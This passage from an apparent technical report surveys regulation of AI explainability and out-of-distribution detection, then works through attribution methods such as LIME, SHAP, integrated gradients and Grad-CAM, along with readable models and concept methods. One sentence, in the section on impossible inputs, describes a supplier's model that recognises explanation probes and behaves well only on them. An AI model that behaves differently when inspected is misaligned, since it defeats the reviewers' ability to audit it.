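The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), like NIST, treats the two tools as parts of one subject. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under the heading of explainability, EASA asks developers to give users explanations suited to their needs and to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which they have established the model's performance. With the second request, EASA comes much closer to asking for OOD detection than the US memoranda do, though its guidance is not law.

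In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI used to show that drugs are safe and effective. Under the guidance, a company first defines the question and the model's role in answering it. The company then judges the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, and plans its evidence to match that risk. Nearly the same two considerations determine which maturity level a simulation needs. FDA guidance does not bind companies, even when final.

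In March 2025, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on explainability as part of AI Airlock, a programme for trying out medical AI under supervision. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is not formal policy. It describes BS/AAMI 34971:2023, a standard that applies the usual risk management for medical devices to machine learning. Where possible, an explanation should show how much weight the model gives to each input, such as blood pressure or cholesterol. If a system is too opaque to explain fully, the manufacturer should justify this and reduce the risk in other ways.

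The participants said that regulators need a global explanation to judge how a device behaves across all patients, while clinicians need a local one for the patient they are treating. They also suggested that the MHRA provide a template for written explainability statements, because current statements often lack detail about how users will interpret them.

One of their test cases was OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from a patient's records, and another matches them to treatments using sources such as clinical guidelines and trials. OncoFlow's developers show clinicians the steps that led to each suggestion. The participants wanted such displays to show which sources the tool had left out, and pointed out that a patient's preferences or social circumstances may never appear in the records. A clinician could therefore follow every step correctly and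 still miss an important fact.

According to the MHRA report, earlier work by the agency found that many explanation methods add another layer of interpretation without showing how the model works, and that many explanations are unclear or not detailed enough to help. Participants raised a similar doubt about SHAP and LIME, two popular ways of estimating how much each input mattered, because both rely on models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing the results of several methods. Agreement would be encouraging, but methods that share an assumption could all be wrong in the same way.

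The report gives far less attention to unfamiliar inputs. It mentions drift and monitoring after a device goes on sale, but not warnings when an individual patient differs from those in the training data.

### Law, guidance and laboratory practice

The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Explanations | Unfamiliar inputs | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Users must be able to interpret high-risk systems; some affected people can demand an explanation | Overseers must be able to notice anomalies | Law, with most high-risk rules applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
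| M-25-21, Vought | Not among the required practices | Monitoring must detect unforeseen circumstances and changes in data | Binding on civilian agencies for high-impact uses |
| NSPM-11, White House | Not mentioned | Systems should maintain performance outside intended conditions | Binding on national security agencies |
| NIST principles, Phillips and colleagues | Reasons should be understandable and accurate | Systems should operate only within their limits | Voluntary |
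| EASA guidance of 2024 | Should suit the user's needs | Developers should monitor the range and distribution of inputs | Guidance |
| Workshop report, MHRA | Should suit the audience | Drift and monitoring only | Not formal policy |
| Sandia's maturity levels | Tested local and global explanations from level 2 | Not covered | Laboratory practice |

The law requires an explanation for some decisions about individuals, such as credit decisions. None of the documents in the table legally requires an OOD detector. An agency can still require either one by contract, and a laboratory can adopt either as its own practice, as Sandia's proposed levels would do for explanations.

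### What the standards lack

The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that governments had made progress on guidance for AI, but that guidance alone could not meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. It called for new standards, regulations and testing methods. Some would apply across all fields and others to a single industry, and the two sets would have to be compatible.

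Government rules and standards are hard to fit together because regulators work so differently. The US aviation regulator usually gets involved early in developing a safety system, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end. An aviation official could therefore ask for more varied training data while the developers are still collecting it. The same request from a road safety official might mean retraining a finished model.

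The committee also doubted that human supervision could fill the gap. Many medical systems advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient, but safety engineers generally expect developers to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention. An explanation can help a radiologist who has time to read it, but not a driver whose automatic brake has half a second to act. An OOD warning could still be useful to the driver if it triggered a safe automatic response.

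Some of the gaps are technical. The National Academies committee found few public datasets for safety-critical applications and wanted benchmarks for detecting novelty and departures from a system's operating domain. Without such datasets and benchmarks, a regulator would struggle to set a minimum detection rate that is comparable across products. The committee likened explanations to debuggers for data, since they can reveal that a model relies on a misleading pattern. But using them takes a lot of labour, and the committee wanted methods that work on a larger scale.

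The National Academies describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from early 2024 that identifies the properties and difficulties of AI in safety functions. A working group formed in late 2023 was drafting a successor, TS 22440, which would set requirements and validation methods. The committee expected it to become a foundation for standards on cars, industrial machinery and process control.

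The engineering society ASME is taking a different approach with its credibility framework. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* presents a proposal by Joshua Kaizer, who works for the US nuclear regulator and chairs the ASME subcommittee on AI. The proposal covers only models that predict physical values, such as temperature or pressure. It begins with axioms, which are statements that must be true of any credible model. An assessor then judges whether the evidence reasonably demonstrates each one.

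Kaizer chose this approach because existing frameworks depend heavily on experience and expert judgement, and may miss kinds of error that nobody has met before. The proposal also treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the data, so one set of axioms should work for both. Sandia instead changed some elements of its simulation framework for learned models, replacing solution verification with explainability. Under Kaizer's proposal, an explanation would count only if it helped to demonstrate an axiom. Although Kaizer works at the nuclear regulator, the framework is still a proposal and not a condition for licensing a reactor.

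## Measuring how much each input mattered

An explanation can count as evidence under either Sandia's levels or Kaizer's axioms only if the reviewer knows what its numbers mean. Many explanation tools produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. Different methods can give different numbers for the same output because they compare that output with different alternatives.

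A small formula is enough to show this. Smith and colleagues used it, with other letters, to test explanation methods:

f = 2a + 3b + cd

Suppose the four inputs vary independently, each with an average of zero, and one case has a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 3. The output is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, and the average output is 0. Input a clearly contributed 2 and b contributed 3, but it is harder to divide the remaining 6 between c and d, because they produce it only together.

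The simplest method, occlusion, replaces one input at a time with a neutral value and records how far the output falls. Setting either c or d to zero removes their whole joint effect of 6. The attributions are 2, 3, 6 and 6, which add up to 17 because occlusion counts that effect twice.

Gradient times input has the same flaw. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly, and software can compute the gradients for every input of a neural network in a single backward pass. In this example the gradients are 2, 3, 3 and 2, and multiplying each by its input again gives 2, 3, 6 and 6.

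### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME. It works on any model that a user can query:

1. The software divides the case into parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
2. It makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the model on each copy.
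3. It weights each copy z by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model g to the results by minimising Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², usually with a limit on how many parts g may use.

The coefficients of g are the attributions. The worked example has 16 copies of the original, one for each way to keep some inputs and set the others to zero. If all the copies count equally, c and d get attributions of 3 each. If the weight halves with every input removed, c and d get 4 each, and if nearly all the weight is on copies close to the original, they get almost 6 each. Two analysts who choose different values of σ can therefore get different explanations of the same output. The fitted model's prediction may also differ from the output it is meant to explain. With halving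 weights, it predicts about 10.3 instead of 11.

LIME's explanations also vary by chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling as a source of uncertainty, since a different set of copies can produce a different explanation. Using more copies reduces this variation but takes longer. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction by an image network took them about ten minutes.

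LIME can still expose serious faults. One classifier sorted online posts into those about atheism and those about Christianity, and was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same misleading pattern, like the snow in the bear photographs.

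### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. To explain a model's output, analysts treat the inputs as the players and the difference between that output and the model's average output as the payout.

When the inputs become known one at a time, each can change the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In the example, c adds nothing if it comes before d and 6 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so c's value is 3, and so is d's. The values are 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 11.

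The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|M| − |S| − 1)! / |M|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every subset S that leaves out input i. The value v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the probability that the inputs before i in a random ordering are exactly those in S. For c, the second bracket is 6 if S contains d and 0 if it does not. The four subsets that contain d have weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, which add up to 1/2, so c gets half of 6, or 3.

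*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together. The values add up to the total, inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, and an input that never changes the result gets none. If a model is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs. These properties hold for any choice of v, so they don't determine how to calculate the expected output when some inputs are unknown.

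The exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra input. Four inputs have 16 subsets and ten have 1,024. Smith and colleagues studied a malicious-PDF detector with 135 inputs, which have about 4 × 10⁴⁰ subsets.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a set of practical approximations called SHAP. The most general, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does but replaces LIME's closeness weights with

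(|M| − 1) / [ C(|M|, |S|) × |S| × (|M| − |S|) ]

where C(|M|, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs has a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two has 1/8. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to match the average output and the actual output exactly. If the software uses every subset, it recovers the Shapley values. In practice it uses a random sample of subsets and accepts some error.

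LIME and Shapley values also compare a prediction with different averages. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's chance of crashing. Shapley values explain why the prediction differs from the average for all drivers, while LIME explains why it differs from the average for similar drivers. For a young driver, age might matter a lot in the first comparison and hardly at all in the second.

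Neither method shows that c and d work only in combination, so a reader who sees 3 and 3 could conclude that each would have added 3 alone. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the Shapley-Taylor index, which can assign credit to pairs of inputs and would give the whole 6 to c and d together. But the PDF detector has 9,045 possible pairs of inputs, too many for anyone to read.

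### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the gradient can be zero for an important input. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by the input attributes none of the rise to x.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

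IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the worked example, with a baseline of zero for all four inputs, the gradient for c equals d, which grows from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying by the change in c, which is 2, gives 3. The gradient for d averages 1, and multiplying by the change in d, which is 3, also gives 3. The gradients for a and b are constant, so their attributions are still 2 and 3, and the total is again 11. The attributions always add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

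Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs. If the first input rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

The result also depends on the baseline. If c starts at 2 and the others at 0, only d changes the product along the line, so d gets 6 and c gets 0.

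| Method | a | b | c | d | Total | Typical cost for one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 | One model run per input |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 | One backward pass |
| LIME, weight halving with each input removed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 13, less a constant of about 2.7 | Often thousands of model runs |
| Shapley values | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | Every subset, or a sample of them |
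| Integrated gradients from zero | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Integrated gradients from c = 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 20 to 300 gradient calls |

For images, integrated gradients usually uses a solid black baseline. A black pixel matches the baseline, so it gets no credit, however the network uses it. On a chest X-ray, air that has leaked out of a lung looks dark. A network might correctly rely on that dark area, but integrated gradients could still give it almost no credit.

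Mathematical proofs about integrated gradients still leave the user to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only their method meets certain reasonable requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets among a class of methods that use a baseline.

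### Grad-CAM: heat maps for images

Software can turn pixel attributions into a heat map by colouring each pixel. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores larger regions instead. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid of numbers, called a feature map, that shows where in the image the filter responded.

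Grad-CAM has two steps. The software first gives each feature map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score y over the map's Z cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds the weighted maps together and sets any negative results to zero, so the heat map does not show evidence against the class. Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell where they respond with 4 and 1, the heat map shows 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a cell where they respond with 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, so the heat map shows 0.

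The method is fast because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. But in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the heat map has only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A map for "tiger cat" could show where the cat was, but not whether the network had used its stripes.

The averaging step can also mislead. Grad-CAM gives a filter the same weight everywhere, even if the filter affects the score only in one corner, so it may highlight a response on the other side of the image that made no difference. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this by multiplying gradients and responses cell by cell. Sarpong and Commey note that maps in this family do not usually divide the output among the pixels, so, unlike Shapley values, their colours do not add up to a meaningful total.

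### Explanations that depend on impossible inputs

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all rely on the model's outputs for altered inputs. When inputs are correlated, many of the altered versions could never occur. For example, the gamma-ray detector for shipping containers spreads each emission line over several neighbouring energy channels, so replacing one channel with its average would leave a notch that no working instrument would record.

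Smith and colleagues showed the problem with a well-known set of flower measurements, in which petal length and petal width rise together. When they changed only the width, many of the new points fell outside the training distribution. Points also fell outside it when they sampled each measurement from its own bell curve, as LIME does for tabular data.

A model may have learned to rely on the correlation between inputs. In one synthetic dataset, no single input separated the two classes, but two of the eight inputs were correlated. A random forest reached 86.6 percent accuracy, while logistic regression, which considers each input separately, reached 52.8 percent, little better than guessing. Changing only one of the correlated inputs breaks the pattern the forest needs.

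Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP's v(S) as the expected output given the known inputs. This expectation would account for correlations between inputs, so the definition does not require impossible inputs. To make the calculation practical, they then assumed that the inputs were independent. Kernel SHAP fills in the unknown inputs with values from other training examples, whether or not these fit the known ones.

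A model's output for an impossible input can be arbitrary. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a handwritten-digit classifier that labelled random noise with 91 percent confidence. They also cite research showing that LIME and SHAP can produce innocent-looking explanations for biased classifiers. A dishonest supplier could build a model that recognises the artificial inputs these methods use and behaves well only on those.

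In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that when a given trained model's confidence drops after an input is removed, there is no ambiguity about the cause, because replacing the input did change the output. They reject a common form of the objection, which holds that nobody can tell whether the drop comes from the lost information or from the strange new input.

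Their own objection is that the explanation may reflect things the model never learned. Suppose a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation tool replaces the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the labelled training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random numbers used to start training and on other settings. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, but this one would partly reflect those random numbers and settings.

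Integrated gradients with a black baseline can have the same problem, because the method runs the network on darkened copies of the image, which may also be unlike the training data. Grad-CAM avoids this particular problem because it runs the network only on the real image.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to fill in unknown inputs with values that fit the known ones. Aas and colleagues extended Kernel SHAP to do this. Smith and colleagues fitted a smooth density to the training data and rejected altered inputs that fell where the density was low. They noted that the same density could also warn of out-of-distribution inputs once the model was in use.

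Modelling correlations between inputs takes extra data and computation. According to Smith and colleagues, Aas and colleagues tested their method on no more than ten inputs, and modelling correlations among many more takes far more examples. With too few examples, the supposedly realistic values are also unreliable.

Conditional sampling also changes what the attributions mean. If a and b in the worked example are always equal, learning that either is 1 reveals that the other is too, which raises the expected output by 5. The conditional Shapley values are then 2.5 and 2.5, whereas values that treat the inputs as independent remain 2 and 3. If 5a replaces 2a + 3b, the model gives the same output for every real case, so the conditional values are still 2.5 and 2.5, even though the new model doesn't use b.

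Giving credit to an input the model doesn't use can be helpful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) relates this to redlining, the denial of loans to particular neighbourhoods. If a lending model uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, conditional Shapley values can reveal this by giving race some of the credit.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends choosing the type of Shapley value to suit the purpose. Values that ignore correlations between inputs suited applicants who wanted to know how to change a model's prediction, while conditional values, which account for correlations, found more of the true factors in an experiment on gene activity. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction between explaining a model and exploring the data.

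The values that ignore correlations are also useful to a government reviewer concerned about attacks. The models 2a + 3b and 5a give different outputs only when a and b differ. An adversary who could set a to 0 while b stayed at 1 would reduce the first model's output from 5 to 3 and the second's from 5 to 0. The reviewer therefore has reason to examine how a model responds to inputs that never occur in ordinary data, but should not present the result as an account of the model's normal operation.

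Qiu and colleagues keep the altered images but use an out-of-distribution detector to discount them. The detector's score runs from 0, for an image no more recognisable than a fully grey one, to 1, for one at least as recognisable as the original. They multiply the model's confidence by this score before calculating the attributions, and report better results for LIME, occlusion and another masking method, RISE. This requires a trained detector, and any errors it makes carry over into the explanation. An image that scores 0 also stays in the calculation, where it counts as though the model had found no sign of the class.

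Developers can instead retrain the model so that the altered inputs resemble its training data. Shapley regression values, an older method, require a separate model for every subset of inputs, which means 16 models for four inputs and more than a million for twenty. The result describes this whole set of models instead of the one in use.

Hase and colleagues retrain only once. They add a second copy of each training text with most of its words hidden at random, which doubles the size of every training batch. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. In a separate test with random words removed, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, which suggests that the altered texts were much less out of distribution for them.

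The test also casts some doubt on realistic filling. For ordinary models, replacing the missing words with plausible ones from a language model often reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best alternative did. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity here, because a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label.

Only those who control a model can retrain it. An agency that can only query a supplier's system would have to persuade the supplier to retrain it, and would then have to use the retrained version, because an explanation of that version would not explain the original.

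### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods from 2016 and 2017 are still standard. Participants at the British medical regulator's workshop in March 2025 discussed SHAP and LIME, and Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey organises the field around Shapley values, integrated gradients, LIME and the Grad-CAM family. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies SHAP to four prediction tasks using US census data, and compares the version that accounts for correlations with the one that doesn't.

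Speed has improved most for models built from decision trees. TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values exactly, in a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves on each and D their depth. For 500 trees with 100 leaves each and a depth of 10, that is about five million, which an ordinary computer can handle. But the values are exact only for the chosen definition of v. TreeSHAP offers two definitions, which give different answers when inputs are correlated. Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate as an estimate of the conditional values.

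For other models, sampling is still the usual compromise. Researchers have analyzed the errors of Kernel SHAP and produced a version without systematic bias, but random error shrinks slowly as samples are added. When software samples random orders of the inputs, halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

Transformers, the networks that underlie today's language models, required new methods. They calculate attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the others. These weights alone do not establish which parts mattered to a prediction, because, as Sarpong and Commey report, very different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. One alternative passes the output score backwards through the whole network, keeping the total constant at each layer.

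Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The most useful entries for a government reviewer would be the baseline and how the software filled in missing inputs. In the worked example, changing the baseline alone reduced c's share of the output from 3 to 0.

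## Models simple enough to read, and explanations by example or concept

Attribution methods describe models that people cannot read, so developers who use a readable model do not need them. The best-known argument for readable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), by the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, which appeared in a journal in 2019.

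### Rudin's argument

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that are themselves models, such as the linear model that LIME fits. If such a model matched the black box everywhere, it would be the same function and nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box on 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and users may not know which cases those are.

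An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so the linear model could have used race to reproduce COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS never used race.

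The claim that explanations must be wrong does not apply to every kind of explanation, because a statement about a model can be true without reproducing the model. In the earlier formula, f = 2a + 3b + cd, setting c to zero lowers the output from 11 to 5. That statement is true but very incomplete, and Rudin criticises incomplete explanations too. For one photograph of a dog, the heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one for "transverse flute".

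Complicated models also leave more room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. Under a weaker proposal, developers would have to report how accurate readable alternatives are, much as a team is asked to justify choosing a black box under Sandia's levels.

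### Trees, scoring systems and additive models

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a prediction. Ordinary software chooses the questions one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. Algorithms for sparse trees and rule lists instead look for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases. One such algorithm, CORELS, produced a model with only three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on that data were similar to those of COMPAS.

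A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Rudin gives an example with five items that predicts arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for being under 25 and one for having at least two arrests. A total of two points corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. A 45-year-old with the same record loses a point for age, for a total of zero and a risk of 26.9 percent.

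An additive model replaces the points with curves:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

Suppose a model predicts how many hours of maintenance a pump will need next year. The baseline β₀ is 20 hours. The age curve adds 8 hours for a nine-year-old pump, the vibration curve subtracts 3 because the pump runs smoothly, and the temperature curve adds 5 because the room is hot. The prediction is 20 + 8 − 3 + 5 = 30 hours. The temperature curve could also rise again for freezing rooms, which a single coefficient in a linear model could not represent.

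A purely additive model cannot represent the effect of inputs that matter only in combination, like c and d in the earlier formula. If heat harms old pumps but not new ones, the model will be wrong about heat's effect on both. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also add terms for selected pairs of inputs, though each pair gives the reader another surface to study.

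### How a readable model can mislead

In the pump model, adding 5 hours to the age curve and subtracting 5 from the temperature curve would leave every prediction unchanged. Developers can remove this ambiguity by making each curve average zero. Correlated inputs are a harder problem. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depended directly on three variables. When they replaced one of these with a variable that closely tracked it, the model's typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. A reader of the second model could easily conclude that the replacement affected the outcome directly.

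This weakens one of Rudin's arguments. Rudin expects accurate readable models to exist in many fields because limited data usually let many different models fit almost equally well, and some of them are probably simple. For the same reason, an accurate simple model may use the wrong variables. Its formula shows exactly how it calculates its predictions but may reveal little about what causes the outcome. This matters when conditions change, because a variable that tracked the real cause in the training data may stop doing so.

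### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 tables and found "no strict trade-off".

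Larger comparisons from 2026 show the same result for older black boxes, but the newest black boxes are more accurate. The newest are tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that take a new table's labelled rows as input and make predictions without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) measured accuracy on four collections of classification tables, using at most 1,600 training rows from each table.

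| Model | CC-18 (69 tables) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost, a large set of decision trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |

EBM was at most 2 points behind CatBoost but as many as 5 behind TabICLv2. The November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods and 51 tables, shows a similar pattern. On average, the best method for each table had 21 percent less error than EBM, 17 percent less than LightGBM (another large set of trees), and 4 percent less than the top-ranked foundation model. Under the rating formula explained in *TabPFN-3* (2026), EBM should beat LightGBM on about 29 tables in 100 and the top-ranked model on about 2.

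*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes that the training and test rows on this leaderboard follow the same pattern, so the ranking doesn't show which model would perform best on unfamiliar cases.

The simplest models can lose much more. On the seven tables in *XNNTab* (2025), which scored models out of 100, single decision trees were 1.5 to 19 points below XGBoost, another set of trees, and logistic regression was 1.5 to 62 points below it. A team that tries one readable model and gets a poor result should try others. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables and found no stable ranking for classification. For predicting quantities, EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

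Eisenberg and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. For each new case, TabICLv2 selects training rows and their method fits a linear formula to them. The method was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average. The formula produces the prediction, so it isn't a post hoc approximation. But it doesn't show why TabICLv2 selected those rows, and an input with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows are selected.

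Raw images and signals are the harder case for Rudin's position. One pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) reports that black boxes usually do better on images, and describes matching their accuracy with truly interpretable models as an unsolved problem. Rudin is more optimistic, citing networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

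Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by turning a signal into a table of measurements. For example, an additive model could use the pulse traits that Emily Mace relies on to judge possible nuclear signals, but it would miss any pattern that those measurements don't capture.

### Counterfactuals

An agency that uses a black box can explain the model's outputs in ways other than attribution. One is the counterfactual, which gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. Anyone who can query the model can check this claim by running the changed application, so a counterfactual can be exactly true of a black box.

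The weakness is that "smallest" can be measured in different ways. Suppose a model uses the earlier formula and flags any case that scores above 8. The example scores 11. Lowering b from 1 to 0 or c from 2 to 1 would remove the flag. So would small changes to all four inputs together, with a straight-line distance of only about 0.6 from the original. All three explanations are correct, but they would lead a reader to different conclusions about what mattered.

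A counterfactual explanation may suggest a small change that is hard or impossible to make. Rudin points out that the minimal change can differ from person to person, since one applicant may find it easier to pay off $1,000 and another to earn more. Software that ignores what people can change may suggest something impossible, such as being five years younger. A counterfactual can also show a smuggler how to get past a detector.

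### Prototypes

Prototype networks answer the question "Which known example does this resemble?" ProtoPNet, the first popular one, classifies a bird photograph as follows:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that each describe one region.
2. The software compares every region with stored prototypes, each taken from part of a training image, such as a sparrow's head or throat.
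3. It scores each comparison with log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)], where d is the distance between the two vectors and ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7.
4. It keeps each prototype's best score and adds these up, with weights, to give a total for each species.

The network uses the similarities to calculate its answer, so the explanation is not a guess made afterwards. But it measures similarity as the distance between lists of numbers that no person can read. It may match two heads by colour while the viewer assumes it matched them by beak shape. Schlinge and colleagues also describe research in which compression artefacts in an image disrupted the comparisons. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed background instead of bird, and its developers added a step after training to remove them.

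### Concepts

Concept-based methods test whether an idea, such as stripes, affects a model's output. In one approach, which uses concept activation vectors, an analyst collects pictures with and without stripes, records the network's internal numbers for each, and finds the direction in those numbers that best separates the two sets. The software then checks whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra". If most of the striped pictures also show grassland, the direction may partly represent grass.

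Concept bottleneck models are built to predict from concepts that people can understand. In a model that identifies birds, one part scores concepts such as "curved beak", and another part predicts the species from those scores. In principle, a person can inspect the scores, correct a wrong one and get a better prediction.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined whether this works as intended on the standard set of bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Classifiers given human annotations of each image identified the species only 37.5 percent of the time, whereas the reported accuracy of common concept models is over 70 percent. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph contains detail that a yes-or-no label omits.

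Much of the extra accuracy came from elsewhere in the picture. When the team restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, some scores for wings and tails depended on the bird's head. In one common type of concept model, covering the relevant body part barely changed the concept's score. A score for "curved beak" may therefore be evidence of the species as a whole, and an expert who corrects it after looking at the beak may not improve the prediction.

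In training data, developers usually give every photograph of a bird species the same concept labels, even when the bird's legs or tail are out of view. A model can therefore score well on concepts by recognising the species first. The shared labels agreed with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time.

### Building known physics into the model

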